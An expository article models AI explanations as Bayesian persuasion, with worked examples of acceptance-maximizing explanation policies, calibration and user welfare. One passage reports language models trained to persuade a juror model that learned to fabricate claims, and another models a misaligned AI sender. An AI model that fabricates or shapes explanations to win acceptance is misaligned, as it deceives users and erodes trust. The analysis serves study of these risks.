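# Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design Models of AI Explanations

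## How an explanation can be modelled as persuasion

Bayesian persuasion is a model from economics in which one party tries to influence another's decision only by choosing what information the other will see, without payments or threats. It is called "Bayesian" because it assumes that the person receiving the information understands how it was chosen and revises her beliefs by the rules of probability. Kamenica's (2019) survey, *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, uses the two terms in its title interchangeably. It presents persuasion alongside two more familiar ways to change what people do, which are to alter their incentives and to make the desired outcome easier to reach.

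Since about 2021, economists and computer scientists have used the model to study the explanations that accompany AI outputs. The *designer* (economists say "sender") chooses what an explanation shows. The designer may be the company that built the system, the firm that deploys it or, in some papers, the AI system itself. The *user* ("receiver") sees the explanation and then makes a decision. The *state* is the fact that the user cares about but cannot see, such as whether the system's recommendation is sound.

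### What an explanation is, and what its supplier wants from it

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define an explanation as a function of the data about a case and the system's prediction for that case. This definition covers many kinds of explanation. A hiring tool may highlight a few lines of a long application, one of the uses Guo and Spiess (2026) consider in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*. A diagnostic system may state its confidence as a percentage. A language model may write out reasons for a prediction, and the experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) used neutral, mildly persuasive and extremely persuasive versions of such reasons. A lender may also advise a rejected applicant on what to change to get a better decision, which the literature calls *recourse*.

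Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation defined this way contains no information beyond the data and the prediction, so an ideal reasoner who already has both gains nothing from it. This result tells us little about people, but it implies that explanations can matter only to users who cannot see the underlying data, or who see it but cannot digest it. Both kinds of user are common. A loan applicant does not know the lender's scoring formula, and a hiring manager may have every application on her desk but no time to read them. The basic persuasion model describes a user who cannot see the data.

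The user's dependence on the designer can harm her when the two want different things, as they often do to some degree. *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Zhang and Wen, 2022) reviews more than 100 papers on systems that recommend products, films or posts and explain why. It distinguishes effectiveness, which is whether an explanation helps users decide more accurately or faster, from persuasiveness, which is whether it makes a click or purchase more likely. It treats effectiveness as a goal of users and persuasiveness as a goal of providers such as sellers. It notes that an explanation meant to increase sales may have to highlight the features that promote sales, even where they do not accurately reflect how the system works. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) finds the same tension in a wider set of systems, where nudging a user in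 a certain direction can conflict with helping her assess whether the recommended option suits her.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) goes further and assumes, without measuring it, that designers have "an overriding incentive to maximize usage as a proxy for profit". This seems about right for a service that depends on subscriptions or advertising, but less so for a hospital that deploys a diagnostic tool and bears the consequences of the tool's mistakes.

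A designer who wants users to accept an AI's advice need not have bad intentions. In *Attribution and Persuasion*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) start from the worry that human experts reject good algorithmic advice, partly because deferring to a machine makes them look dispensable. A designer who overcomes that reluctance may benefit everyone. The persuasion model requires only that, in some states, the designer would like the user to accept the advice and the user would reject it if she knew the state.

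### The game, step by step

Before the game starts, designer and user share a *prior*, a probability that each of them attaches to the state. For a hiring tool this could be the share of recommended candidates who turn out well. Kamenica's survey then gives the timing in six steps, which look like this for an AI explanation:

1. The designer chooses an *explanation policy*, a rule that fixes, for every state, the probability of showing each possible explanation.
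2. The user learns which policy the designer has chosen.
3. Chance settles the state: this candidate would do well in the job, or would not.
4. Chance picks an explanation, using the probabilities that the policy attaches to that state.
5. The user sees the explanation and revises her prior into a *posterior*, her new probability for the state.
6. The user takes the action that is best for her given the posterior, and both parties receive whatever that action is worth to them in that state.

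Step 5 uses Bayes' rule. Writing *e* for the explanation on the screen,

Pr(sound | e) = Pr(e | sound) × Pr(sound) / Pr(e)

where Pr(e) is the overall frequency of that explanation, over sound and unsound recommendations together. An explanation that appears equally often in both states leaves the prior where it was, however well it reads. In step 6 there is usually some lowest posterior at which the user will follow the recommendation, her *acceptance threshold*. At exactly that value she is indifferent, and the convention in this literature is that she then does what the designer prefers.

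The policy attaches explanations to states, which seems to require that somebody on the designer's side know the truth, and often nobody knows whether a recommendation is sound. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) address this in *Bayesian Persuasion*, the paper that gave the model its name and standard form, by redefining the state as the result of the most informative test the designer could run. The policy then determines how much of that result reaches the user. For an AI system, the state becomes something like "what the developer's best available check would show", and the rest of the model stays the same. The model then does not cover errors that even the best check would miss.

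Kamenica and Gentzkow introduce their model with a courtroom example. A judge must convict or acquit, and she wants to be right, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least one half. A prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of guilt. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, what to ask an expert) and must by law report the full outcome. If he investigates nothing, the judge always acquits, because innocence is more likely. If his investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30 percent of the time.

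The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate investigation. Suppose it returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three out of every seven innocent ones. Of 1,000 defendants, 300 are guilty and 700 are innocent, so it returns "guilty" for all 300 guilty defendants and for 300 innocent ones. The probability of guilt among those 600 is exactly one half, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. She acquits the other 400, certain that they are innocent. She therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, even though she knows that 70 percent are innocent and knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

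An explanation can persuade through *pooling*, which means giving the same signal in different states so that the user cannot tell them apart. Under the opposite policy, *full disclosure*, the user can always identify the state.

### Why posteriors average to the prior

The judge's two posteriors in the example are 0 and 0.5. She holds the belief 0 in 40 percent of cases and the belief 0.5 in 60 percent, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is her prior. This is no accident of the numbers. Multiply Bayes' rule through by Pr(e), then add up over all the explanations that the policy can produce:

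Pr(e) × Pr(sound | e) = Pr(e | sound) × Pr(sound)

Σ Pr(e) × Pr(sound | e) = Pr(sound) × Σ Pr(e | sound) = Pr(sound)

The last sum equals 1 because a sound recommendation always comes with some explanation. So under any policy, the posteriors, each weighted by how often it occurs, average to the prior. Economists call this condition Bayes plausibility.

No choice of explanations can make a rational user more confident on average, so if some explanations raise her confidence, others must lower it. In the courtroom example, each conviction requires a posterior probability of guilt of at least 0.5, but the posteriors must average 0.3, so the prosecutor can secure a conviction at most 60 percent of the time.

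Even with the average belief fixed, the prosecutor can gain, because decisions usually change in steps. The judge would acquit at 0.3 anyway, so he loses nothing when her belief in some cases falls from 0.3 to 0, and this lets him raise it to 0.5 in the rest, where the verdict changes. If the judge instead set sentences in strict proportion to her belief, and the prosecutor cared only about their length, the average sentence would be the same under every possible investigation and he would gain nothing from any of them. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that the designer gains if the user would not already do what he wants, there is some news he would be glad to share, and a slight change in her belief would not by itself change her action. When a user accepts every recommendation by default, a designer who only wants acceptance has no reason to tell her anything.

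They also prove that averaging is the only restriction Bayes' rule imposes, so any collection of posteriors whose weighted average is the prior can come from some policy. The policy can be calculated from the posteriors and their frequencies. For example, the share of innocent defendants who get the result "guilty" is the posterior probability of innocence after that result, times the frequency of that result, divided by the prior probability of innocence. Here that is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, or three sevenths.

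Kamenica remarks that the user's beliefs in this model are well calibrated, so the state holds in half of the cases in which she assigns it a probability of one half. An AI system's stated confidence could likewise pass every calibration test, with 70 percent of the "70 percent" cases turning out right, and still come from a policy that the designer chose to maximize acceptance. An auditor therefore cannot tell from calibration alone how much information the designer withheld from the user.

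All of this assumes that the user knows the policy and takes it into account. Guo and Spiess call such a user *sophisticated*. A *naive* user takes in the highlighted facts but ignores why the algorithm chose them. If a hiring tool highlights only applicants' strengths, a naive manager raises her opinion of every applicant, so her posteriors no longer average to her prior.

### Commitment, talk and evidence

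The prosecutor's success also depends on what the law requires of him. Under *commitment*, the designer fixes the explanation policy in advance, the user knows it, and the designer cannot depart from it once the state is known. Under unverifiable talk, which economists call cheap talk, the designer knows the state and can claim anything without penalty, so the user has to judge each claim by the designer's motives. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled this case in 1982. Under verifiable evidence, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom assumed in papers from 1981, the designer may leave things out but must show only what is true.

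Kamenica and Gentzkow list situations in which commitment is a fair approximation. Prosecutors have a legal duty to disclose evidence that favours the accused. A school sets a grading policy, or a rating agency a scoring procedure, and then applies it to everybody. Medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling any patients. An algorithm that highlights features resembles the grading policy, since the same code runs on every case. The model also requires that users know what the code does, and it is far less obvious that they do. Where commitment fails, the model still gives an upper bound on what the designer can gain from a rational user, because Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a designer with commitment does at least as well as he would in any other communication game.

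The basic game does not cover outright invention, which language models can do. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small language models play the prosecutor and another language model play the juror, using trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Training rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for how far the juror's belief in guilt had moved by the end. Against a juror whose initial belief in guilt was 0.1, the prosecutor made up about one claim per game before training and more than six after 100 training steps. For the smaller of the two main models, the average shift in belief grew from 0.49 to 0.86.

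The averaging constraint rules out an average shift of that size if the juror's prior is right and she knows how the prosecutor behaves. The comparison is loose, because the researchers assigned the starting belief of 0.1, which was not an estimate of the share of defendants who were guilty. Even so, these results show that, at least when the audience is a language model, optimising for belief alone can lead a system to plain fabrication, which falls outside the persuasion game.

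### How the idea reached AI explanations

Kamenica and Gentzkow credit Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler with very similar mathematics in their study of repeated games where one player knows more than the other. The modern form appeared in two papers in 2009, a draft by Rayo and Segal (2009) dated 1 May and a working paper by Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) issued in November. In Rayo and Segal's draft, the sender knows how profitable a "prospect" is and how relevant it is to the receiver. The sender might be an internet advertising platform, a seller, a rating agency or a school. The published version of the draft, *Optimal Information Disclosure* (Rayo and Segal, 2010), shows that the sender typically does best by pooling "baits", which are relevant but less profitable, with "switches", which are profitable but less relevant. The courtroom became the standard example, but Rayo and Segal's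 advertising platform is much closer to an AI recommender.

Over the next decade economists applied the model to school grades, bank stress tests, medical testing and routing software. *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2021) applies it to algorithmic decisions about people. In the paper, a decision maker such as a bank keeps its scoring rule secret and instead recommends an action to each applicant. Harris and colleagues believe they were the first to use persuasion tools for applicants who respond strategically to a predictive model that is not public. The bank in their model satisfies the commitment assumption because it fixes its rule for making recommendations before it trains the scoring model.

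Two models from 2024 shifted the focus from the person being assessed to the professional who uses the system. In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024), a principal designs an algorithm's public prediction as a signal to a human agent who has private information. The principal can also act on the prediction directly. Li and colleagues compare an AI that shows a doctor the basis for its recommendation with one that gives only the recommendation.

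The 2026 papers differ in what they assume the designer wants. Guo and Spiess, who trace their highlighting policies back to both founding papers, assume for their main results that the designer shares the user's goals, and consider a designer with other goals only in a footnote and an extension. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, assume that the designer's and user's goals conflict. Their sender is a misaligned AI system that sees the true state, a string of ones and zeros, and wants the human to guess "one" as often as possible, while the human only wants to guess correctly. They ask how much useful information the human still receives. They also keep the assumption that the AI system commits to its policy and that the human knows it, which is a strong assumption for a language model that writes its reasons afresh each time.

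## Deriving the explanation policy that wins the most acceptance

Suppose a firm, the designer, supplies a tool that recommends one action per case, such as hiring a particular candidate. In this invented example, the recommendation is sound in 60 percent of cases, and the user knows this rate. She gains 1 if she accepts a sound recommendation, loses 4 if she accepts an unsound one, and gets 0 if she refuses. The loss is larger because a bad hire costs much more than a good one brings in. The firm earns the same fee for every recommendation she accepts, and it knows from its own checks which ones are sound.

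If the user's posterior is p, accepting is worth this much to her on average:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 = 5p − 4

This is zero or more when p is at least 0.8, so 0.8 is her acceptance threshold. Without an explanation, her belief stays at the prior of 0.6 and she always refuses. Under full disclosure, she accepts only the sound recommendations, so acceptance is 60 percent, but the designer can raise it to 75 percent with a different policy.

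### From the obedience condition to 75 percent

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the designer never needs more explanations than the user has actions. Suppose two explanations both lead her to accept, so her posterior is at least 0.8 after either one. If the designer merged them, her new posterior would be an average of those two, which is also at least 0.8, and she would still accept. The designer can merge all the explanations that lead her to refuse in the same way. That leaves one convincing explanation and one weak one. Their wording does not matter in this model, only how often each appears in each state.

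Let *a* be the share of sound cases in which the designer shows the convincing explanation, and *b* the share of unsound cases in which it does so. The *obedience condition* requires that accepting after the convincing explanation is in the user's interest:

0.6a × 1 − 0.4b × 4 ≥ 0, which gives b ≤ 0.375a

Acceptance is 0.6a + 0.4b. Raising *a* increases acceptance directly and loosens the limit on *b*, so the designer sets a = 1 and b = 0.375. Acceptance is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.75.

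Of 1,000 recommendations, 600 are sound and 400 are unsound. The designer shows the convincing explanation for all 600 sound ones and for 150 of the unsound ones. Of these 750, 80 percent are sound, which is just enough for the user to accept them all. She gains 1 from accepting a sound recommendation and loses 4 from accepting an unsound one, so four sound recommendations offset one unsound one. The 600 sound ones therefore exactly offset the 150 unsound ones, and her net gain is zero.

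Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that two features of this policy hold more widely. First, when the user takes the action the designer likes least, she is certain that it is the right one. Here she refuses 250 recommendations, all of them unsound. If one were sound, the designer could move it to the convincing pile, gaining that acceptance and room for a quarter of an unsound one. Second, under a mild condition, when the policy persuades her to accept, she is only just willing to. Here, a posterior above 0.8 would mean that the designer could have added more unsound recommendations to the convincing pile.

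When the prior is below the threshold, acceptance under the best policy is the prior divided by the threshold. If the user's loss from a bad hire were 9 instead of 4, her threshold would be 0.9 and acceptance would fall to 67 percent. If the loss were only 1.5, her threshold would be 0.6, she would accept everything without an explanation, and the designer would do best to give none. The smaller loss brings her preferences closer to the designer's, and she learns less as a result. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that this can happen in general, and that earlier work on strategic communication had found the opposite.

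### The same answer from a graph

The designer's payoff here is 1 if the user accepts and 0 if the user doesn't. The graph of this payoff against the user's posterior, which runs from 0 to 1, is a step with height 0 below a posterior of 0.8 and height 1 from 0.8 up.

A policy that gives the user one of two posteriors, one on each side of the prior, corresponds to a straight line between two points on this graph. The line's height at the prior, 0.6, is the policy's acceptance rate. Full disclosure gives posteriors of 0 and 1, and the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has height 0.6 at the prior. Moving the right end back to 0.8, where the step begins, raises that height to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. No line does better, because the user would not accept at a posterior below 0.8, and moving the left end away from 0 lowers the line at the prior.

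The *concave envelope* of the graph is the lowest curve that never dips below the graph and never bends upwards. Here it rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the posterior goes from 0 to 0.8, then stays flat. Kamenica and Gentzkow, who call it the concave closure, prove that its height at the prior is the most the designer can get from any policy. The envelope therefore gives the highest possible acceptance rate for every prior, such as 37.5 percent at a prior of 0.3 and 87.5 percent at 0.7. It also shows which posteriors to aim for, here 0 and 0.8. The 37.5 percent follows from these posteriors by the same calculation as in the courtroom example.

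### The same answer from a linear programme

A graph of this kind works only for two or three states. For larger problems, Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, write the designer's task as a linear programme, which means maximising a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums. It has one variable for each pair of a state and an action, namely the probability that the designer recommends that action in that state. For the hiring tool it reduces to this:

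maximise 0.6a + 0.4b

subject to 0.6a − 1.6b ≥ 0

and 0.6(1 − a) − 1.6(1 − b) ≤ 0

with a and b between 0 and 1

The first constraint is the obedience condition for accepting. The second is the obedience condition for refusing: a user who sees the weak explanation must not prefer to accept. In this example, the second holds whenever the first does. The remaining policies form a triangle. At its corners, the convincing explanation never appears (acceptance 0), appears in all sound cases only (60 percent), or appears in all sound cases and 37.5 percent of unsound ones (75 percent). Acceptance is a weighted sum, so it reaches its maximum at a corner, in this case the third.

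Suppose the firm must pay a penalty for every unsound recommendation the user accepts. If the penalty is smaller than the fee, even at 90 percent of it, the firm still makes money on these recommendations, so the best corner and the resulting explanations stay the same. If the penalty is larger than the fee, the best corner is full disclosure.

### When the designer has only a confidence score

Few firms know whether each recommendation is sound. In a graded version of the example, the firm's best check is a calibrated confidence score, meaning that, for instance, 70 percent of recommendations scored 0.7 are sound. The scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so half of all recommendations are sound instead of 60 percent. The user's threshold is still 0.8.

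If the tool displays every score, the user accepts the top 20 percent of recommendations. If it displays nothing, she goes by the average score of 0.5 and accepts none. Now suppose the designer gives the same convincing explanation for every score above 0.6. Those scores average 0.8, so she accepts all of those recommendations, and acceptance doubles to 40 percent.

The user requires a score of 0.8, so she would reject a case with a score of 0.7 on its own. She accepts it in the pool because the clear cases make up for the doubtful ones. Scores from 0.8 to 1 exceed her requirement by 0.1 on average, and scores from 0.6 to 0.8 fall short by 0.1 on average. Each range holds a fifth of the cases, so the excess runs out exactly at 0.6. The designer uses the excess on the cases just below 0.8 because every acceptance earns the same fee and these cases use up the least excess. A case with a score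 of 0.3 would use up as much as five cases with a score of 0.7.

Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni (2026), in *No Extra Signals Needed*, prove a bound that confirms the 40 percent figure. When scores are uniform, an explanation that leads the user to expect an average score of *m* ≥ 1/2 can appear in at most a fraction 2(1 − *m*) of cases. A pool of any given size has the highest average when it contains the highest scores, and the top 40 percent of scores average exactly 0.8.

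Drawing the concave envelope over the average score instead would give 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 percent, but Kamenica and Gentzkow warn that in problems like this the envelope is only an upper bound. To reach it, the designer would need every refused case to have a score of 0, and practically none do. A firm that knew the truth about every case could win 62.5 percent, which is 22.5 points more than this firm can win, because this firm is uncertain about its cases and pooling them cannot make its information more precise.

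*The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion* (Dworczak and Martini, 2019) gives a way to check such answers when the designer's payoff depends only on the average. It models the designer as a consumer who buys posterior beliefs, with the prior as the budget. In the example, let the price be 0 for scores up to 0.6, then rise in a straight line to 1 at a score of 0.8 and 2 at a score of 1. The average price over all cases is 0.4, which is the designer's budget. An explanation wins acceptance only if the cases that receive it have an average score of at least 0.8, where the price is at least 1. Because the price function is convex, the average price of the cases in a pool is at least the price at their average score. Accepted cases therefore use up at least 1 of the budget each on average, so no policy can win acceptance in more than 40 percent of cases.

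An ordinary confidence display can carry out this policy and stay perfectly calibrated by showing "80%" for every score above 0.6. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) show that when a designer chooses a display for their own benefit and it must be perfectly calibrated, the problem is the same as Bayesian persuasion. They also consider displays that may have a small calibration error, assuming that the user takes the displayed number at face value. In that case, if the designer's payoff depends only on the displayed number, the best display for the designer overstates high probabilities, understates low ones and is accurate in between.

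Small calibration errors can raise acceptance considerably. In the example, an average calibration error of 0.025 would let the designer show "80%" for every score above 0.5. Acceptance would rise from 40 to 50 percent, although the true rate among those cases is 75 percent.

### When pooling, full disclosure or silence is best

Whether pooling helps the designer depends on the shape of its payoff as a function of the user's posterior. In the two-state example, the payoff jumps at 0.8. Suppose instead that the user relies on the tool in proportion to her posterior, and that the firm's profit is the square root of her reliance. Extra reliance then adds less and less profit, so the payoff curve is concave and a line between any two of its points lies below it. At the prior of 0.6, silence earns √0.6, or about 0.77, and full disclosure earns 0.6. If profit is instead the square of her reliance,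 the curve is convex and such lines lie above it. Silence then earns 0.36, and full disclosure still earns 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, in general, silence is best for a concave payoff and full disclosure for a convex one.

A designer who wants exactly what the user wants has a convex payoff, so it tells her everything. In the example, its payoff would be zero up to a posterior of 0.8 and 5p − 4 above that, and full disclosure would give both of them an expected payoff of 0.6 per case.

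Most tools have many users with different thresholds, so the designer's payoff from a posterior is the share of users whose thresholds are no higher than that posterior. If most thresholds are close to one value, this share rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the posterior increases, which gives an S-shaped curve. *On Monotone Persuasion* (Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk, 2024) explains why the best policy for such a curve reveals low states exactly and pools high ones, a pattern economists call upper censorship. The convex lower part of the curve favours telling states apart, and the concave upper part favours pooling them. The graded example is an extreme case in which every user has the same threshold. There, the designer loses nothing by revealing scores below 0.6 and gains by pooling those above it.

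The pattern fails when thresholds cluster around two values, for example because some users are trusting and others wary. The payoff curve can then be M-shaped, meaning concave at both ends and convex in the middle, and the best policy may give the same explanation for very low and very high scores and a different one for scores in between.

### Computing the best policy

The linear programme becomes unwieldy when the user chooses among many options. If a tool ranks ten candidates and each could be any of five types, there are 5¹⁰ states, nearly 10 million, and the programme has ten variables for each state.

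An example from Dughmi and Xu shows what the designer can gain in problems of this kind. An adviser recommends one of two stocks. Each is equally likely to have a low, moderate or high short-term return, and only moderate ones do well in the long run. The investor cares about the short run and the adviser about the long run. If the adviser reveals everything, the investor picks a stock that does well in the long run one time in three, and revealing nothing gives the same rate. If the adviser instead recommends the moderate stock whenever exactly one is moderate, and either stock at random otherwise, the investor ends up with a good long-term stock five times in nine. She follows the advice because a moderate stock returns slightly more in the short run than the average of a low one and a high one.

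Dughmi and Xu prove that the difficulty of the general problem depends on how the options' types are distributed. If the types are independent and follow the same distribution, an algorithm can find the exact optimum in time that grows polynomially with the number of options. A much simpler method, which labels each option "high" or "low" separately, is guaranteed to achieve about 63 percent of the best payoff if payoffs are never negative. If the types are independent but follow different distributions, computing the designer's best payoff is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a class of counting problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

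Often the designer does not know the distribution and can only draw sample cases from it. For this setting they give an algorithm that comes within any chosen margin of the best payoff, as long as the user will follow advice that falls short of her best option by up to the same margin. The number of samples is polynomial but can be large. With ten options, payoffs between −1 and 1, and a margin of 0.1, their formula gives more than a billion. They also prove that no algorithm with a limited number of samples can guarantee either exact obedience with a nearly optimal payoff or an optimal payoff with near obedience.

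The best policy for the hiring tool puts the user exactly at her threshold, so even a small error in estimating the rate of sound recommendations can make it fail. If the true rate is 59.9 percent instead of 60, the convincing explanation leaves a user who knows this at a posterior of 0.799, and acceptance drops from 75 percent to zero. A cautious designer would leave a margin, for example by aiming for a posterior of 0.82 and showing the convincing explanation in about 33 percent of unsound cases. Acceptance would fall only to 73 percent, and the user would still accept after a convincing explanation as long as the true rate was at least 57 percent.

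*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) takes another approach to unknown distributions. The designer learns a predictor from past data, and its predictions must be right on average across the cases where they would lead a given user to take a given action. Within a finite class of predictors, the algorithm finds the best one for the designer without needing much data.

### The price of a policy that an auditor can check

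The 37.5 percent policy would be hard to audit. The firm in effect tosses a weighted coin for each unsound recommendation, and nobody can tell from a single case whether it used the right weights. The sampling algorithm is even harder to audit, because it computes each recommendation separately and never writes out the whole policy.

A policy without randomness can still be hard to explain. *Explainable Information Design* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a school that turns students' averages, uniformly distributed between 0 and 100, into letter grades. A top company hires students whose grade implies an expected average of at least 80, and a second company hires those whose expected average is between 40 and 80. The school earns 1 for each student the top company hires and 0.9 for each one the second company hires. Its best scheme gives an A to everyone above 77.5 or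 below 2.5, and a B to the rest. This earns 0.925 per student, against 0.9 for giving no grades at all. A school is unlikely to publish such a scheme, but a simple cutoff at 80 earns almost as much, 0.92.

Chen and colleagues call a policy explainable if it cuts the scale into consecutive intervals and gives each interval its own explanation. The word describes the policy here, not the AI system. The *price of explainability* is the best payoff from such a policy divided by the best payoff from any policy with the same number of explanations, so a value of 1 means the designer loses nothing by using an explainable policy. The value is 1 for concave, convex and S-shaped payoffs. For other payoffs it can be lower, but they prove that it is never below one half and can come arbitrarily close to it.

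The proof turns the best unrestricted policy into a simple one. Some optimal policy divides the scale into intervals and uses at most two explanations within each. Where there are two, the designer keeps the more valuable one and gives it a block of its own at one end of the interval. This preserves all of that explanation's value, which is at least half of the interval's total.

When scores are uniform, the guarantee improves to two thirds, although Chen and colleagues could prove this for general payoffs only if the simple policy was allowed 50% more explanations. Bacchiocchi and colleagues have since shown that the extra explanations are unnecessary. The best possible guarantee is two thirds with three or more explanations and one half with two. The example that reaches two thirds is rather contrived, since the designer earns something only if the user's average score is exactly one third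 or exactly two thirds.

When a tool's users have similar thresholds, then, the designer loses nothing by using a simple policy, which limits what an auditor can achieve by insisting on one. In the graded example, the best policy is already a single cut at 0.6, so it would pass any test of simplicity even though it doubles acceptance by pooling. Requiring simplicity has a large effect in the two-state example. If the designer may not randomize, it must treat all unsound cases alike, and its best choice is full disclosure, with acceptance at 60 percent instead of 75. Kolotilin and colleagues prove a more general result. When states are discrete and the payoff is S-shaped, the best simple policy has the same cut-off state as the best unrestricted one, and either pools that state completely or reveals it completely.

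Restricting the designer to simple policies can also reduce its payoff when scores are continuous, if the payoff is M-shaped. Kolotilin and colleagues show that when the best unrestricted policy groups scattered scores together, the best simple policy either uses a single cutoff or reveals nothing, and earns strictly less. They apply this to a government that censors the media in a polarised society, and find that it either bans every outlet or permits a single moderate outlet.

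Simple policies can be harder to find than complicated ones. Chen and colleagues prove that computing the best set of cuts is NP-hard even when the designer's payoff is always 0 or 1, so a fast exact method is unlikely to exist. If the payoff changes smoothly, dividing the scale into small steps and building up the best cuts from left to right comes as close to the optimum as desired. If the payoff has jumps, a fast algorithm gets within a small error of the guaranteed one half.

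These guarantees are for a single scale, and they weaken as the number of features grows. If the state has *m* features and the designer may use any convex regions, Chen and colleagues prove that the guarantee falls to exactly 1/(m + 1), or one tenth for nine features. Convex regions can still be awkward to describe, and auditors would probably prefer rules that set a range for each feature, such as an income above one figure and debts below another. Policies made of such rules have no general guarantee. In one example from Chen and colleagues, with two features and two explanations, the best such policy earns the designer nothing, while the best unrestricted policy earns the maximum.

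## Measuring what the user loses when interests diverge

Full disclosure would give the user of the hiring tool an average payoff of 0.6 per recommendation. Under the policy that is best for the firm, she gets 0, because her losses from the 150 unsound recommendations she accepts cancel out her gains from the 600 sound ones. She would also get 0 without the tool, because she would refuse everything. The firm's policy raises acceptance by 15 percentage points and removes the entire benefit she would get from what the firm knows.

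The same thing happens in the graded version, where the firm has only a confidence score. Accepting a recommendation with score *s* is worth 5*s* − 4 to her on average. If she sees every score, she accepts those above 0.8. These are a fifth of all cases and are worth 0.5 each on average, so her payoff is 0.10 per recommendation. If the firm pools every score above 0.6, the accepted cases have an average score of 0.8, so her payoff is 0.

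The judge in the courtroom example doesn't gain from the prosecutor's investigation either. Kamenica and Gentzkow give her a payoff of 1 for each correct verdict. If she acquits everyone, she is right about 70 percent of defendants. After the investigation she is still right about 70 percent, but in every 1,000 cases she convicts 300 innocent people instead of acquitting 300 guilty ones.

### What the average guarantee covers

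A sophisticated user never does worse on average with an explanation than without one, because she can always ignore it and act on her prior. Her payoff at posterior p is the larger of 0 and 5p − 4. This function is convex and her posteriors average to her prior, so her average payoff is at least her payoff at the prior. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2016) proves that when a user chooses between two actions, her payoff always lies between what she would get with no disclosure and with full disclosure. The firm's best policy in the hiring example gives her only the no-disclosure payoff.

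The guarantee applies only to the average. One in five of the recommendations she accepts is unsound, so a manager who makes ten hires based on convincing explanations has an 89 percent chance of at least one bad hire. The gains and losses may also fall on different people. If a hospital used a tool with these payoffs to choose treatments, the average effect would be zero, but the benefits to some patients would not compensate those who were harmed.

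"Not harmed on average" is also an easy standard to meet, since a tool that displays nothing meets it. It compares the user with someone who has no tool, even though the firm could have given her 0.6 and lost only sales. Because the firm's best policy leaves her with exactly zero, any subscription fee or reading time makes her worse off than having no tool.

She must also have the right prior. Suppose she believes that 60 percent of recommendations are sound, but the firm knows that the rate has fallen to 50 percent. If the firm keeps its policy, she accepts 500 sound recommendations and about 188 unsound ones, and loses 0.25 per recommendation while believing that she breaks even. Different priors can also make persuasion possible where it otherwise would not be. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* describes a politician who runs a policy trial to make a bureaucrat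 work harder. If the two share a prior, no trial raises the bureaucrat's effort on average, because his effort is a concave function of what he expects. This argument fails if their priors differ.

The guarantee does not hold for a naive user, who accepts any recommendation whose explanation reads convincingly. If the firm finds that its users are naive, it does best to make every explanation convincing. A naive user then accepts all 1,000 recommendations, gaining 600 on the sound ones and losing 1,600 on the unsound ones, for a payoff of −1.0 per recommendation. In the graded version her payoff is −1.5. If the firm must use one policy for naive and sophisticated users, it will make every explanation convincing only when more than 75 percent of them are naive. Otherwise it earns more from the 37.5 percent policy, under which both groups accept 75 percent of recommendations, so the presence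 of sophisticated users protects the naive ones.

### How much alignment the user needs

Most firms care somewhat about what happens to their customers, if only because unhappy customers leave. We can model this by having the designer earn 1 for each acceptance plus *w* times the user's payoff. In the graded version, an accepted case with score *s* is worth 1 + *w*(5*s* − 4) to the designer.

With a weight of 1, this is positive for every score above 0.6, so the firm wants her to accept exactly the cases it already gets her to accept when it cares only about sales, and she still gets nothing. With a weight of 0.5, the firm would like her to accept everything above 0.4, but she would refuse a pool that weak, so it again stops at 0.6. Only weights above 1 help her. With a weight of 2, the firm pools only the scores above 0.7, and she gets 0.075 of the possible 0.10. For weights above 1, she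 falls short of the full 0.10 by 0.1/*w*², which is only about 0.006 at a weight of 4. A firm that values each point of its customers' payoff as much as a sale may therefore be worth no more to them than a firm that values only sales.

How much weight a firm must put on the user's payoff before it gives up the extra acceptances depends on how much they harm her. In the two-state version, each unsound recommendation she accepts lowers her payoff by 4, so a firm with a weight above 0.25 no longer wants her to accept any of them, and her payoff jumps from 0 to 0.6 at that point. In the graded version, the extra cases are near misses that each lower her payoff only slightly, so the firm must put much more weight on her payoff before it gives them up.

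She still benefits from being able to refuse, because if she handed the decision to a firm with a weight of 0.5, it would accept every case with a score above 0.4, and she would lose 0.3 per recommendation. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that when a person and an AI system face the same distribution of problems, handing over every problem is rational only if their values are almost identical. Handing over particular types of problem can be rational even with moderate misalignment, if the system is accurate enough to make up for it. The result assumes that both parties are ideal Bayesian reasoners.

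Greater alignment between the designer and the user can reduce the information the user gets. *The comparative statics of persuasion* (2022) models greater alignment as a change that makes the designer's payoff depend more on the user's. If the designer's payoff has a suitable single-peaked form, a convex change of this kind leads to more disclosure, but a concave change can lead to strictly less. Disclosure spreads out the user's beliefs, which makes both parties' payoffs more variable, and a concave change makes the designer dislike that variation.

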